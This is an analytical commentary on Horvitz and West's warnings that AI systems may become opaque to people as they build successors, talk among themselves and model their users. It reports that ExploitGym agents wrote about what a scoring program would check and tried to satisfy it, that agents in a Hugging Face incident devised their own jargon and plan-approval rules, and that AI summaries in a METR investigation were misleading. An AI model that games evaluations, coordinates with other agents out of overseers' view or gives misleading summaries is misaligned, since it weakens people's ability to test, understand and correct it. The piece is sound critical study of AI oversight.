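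Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems. People can still see the results, but they understand less and less of the process behind them. AI systems already help develop other systems to some extent, as the training of DeepSeek-AI's V4 shows, but the loss of understanding is mostly a forecast. Horvitz and West write that such cycles "can outpace human understanding". This is plausible, but nobody has shown that each generation of models is harder to explain than the last, and Cammarata found newer image networks easier to read than InceptionV1. Engineers could also record what each model contributed, if they did so from the start.

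Interactional opacity arises when AI agents communicate with one another in ways that people can't understand. Horvitz and West expect agents' communication to drift away from human language. The Hugging Face incident, which became public after their editorial, partly tests this expectation. Within days, the agents had invented their own abbreviations, mailboxes and rules for approving one another's plans. METR found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, but they were still recognisably compressed English, and the investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. The agents had developed a jargon that outsiders could learn, as people who work together often do.

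Horvitz and West also describe a growing asymmetry. An assistant that works with someone for years could build a detailed model of that person, including their fears and need to belong, while the person understands the assistant less and less. Chatbots already store facts about their users, but the more intimate knowledge is a prediction about systems that people have not yet used for long. Another concern is that models could learn to recognise tests and produce what the evaluators expect. Part of this has already happened. The ExploitGym agents wrote at length about what the scoring program would check for and tried to satisfy it. Horvitz and West recommend adding tests that more closely resemble real use.

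They also suggest that AI systems that help build their successors should produce explanations for people to examine. But researchers in the METR investigation already depended on AI summaries because the records were too long to read, and some of the summaries were misleading in ways that took time to notice. AI explanations would therefore need independent checks, at least some of them done by people.

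Horvitz and West's central warning is that, "without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible", people may come to depend on systems they can neither understand nor guide (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). Whether the window for such efforts is narrowing depends on how fast the systems are changing and how fast researchers are learning to explain them. Many organisations measure the systems' abilities every few months, but there is no agreed measure of how well people understand them. Horvitz and West also worry that people will lose interest in understanding AI, which would be easier to track, for instance by asking the same people every year how often they question a chatbot's answer.
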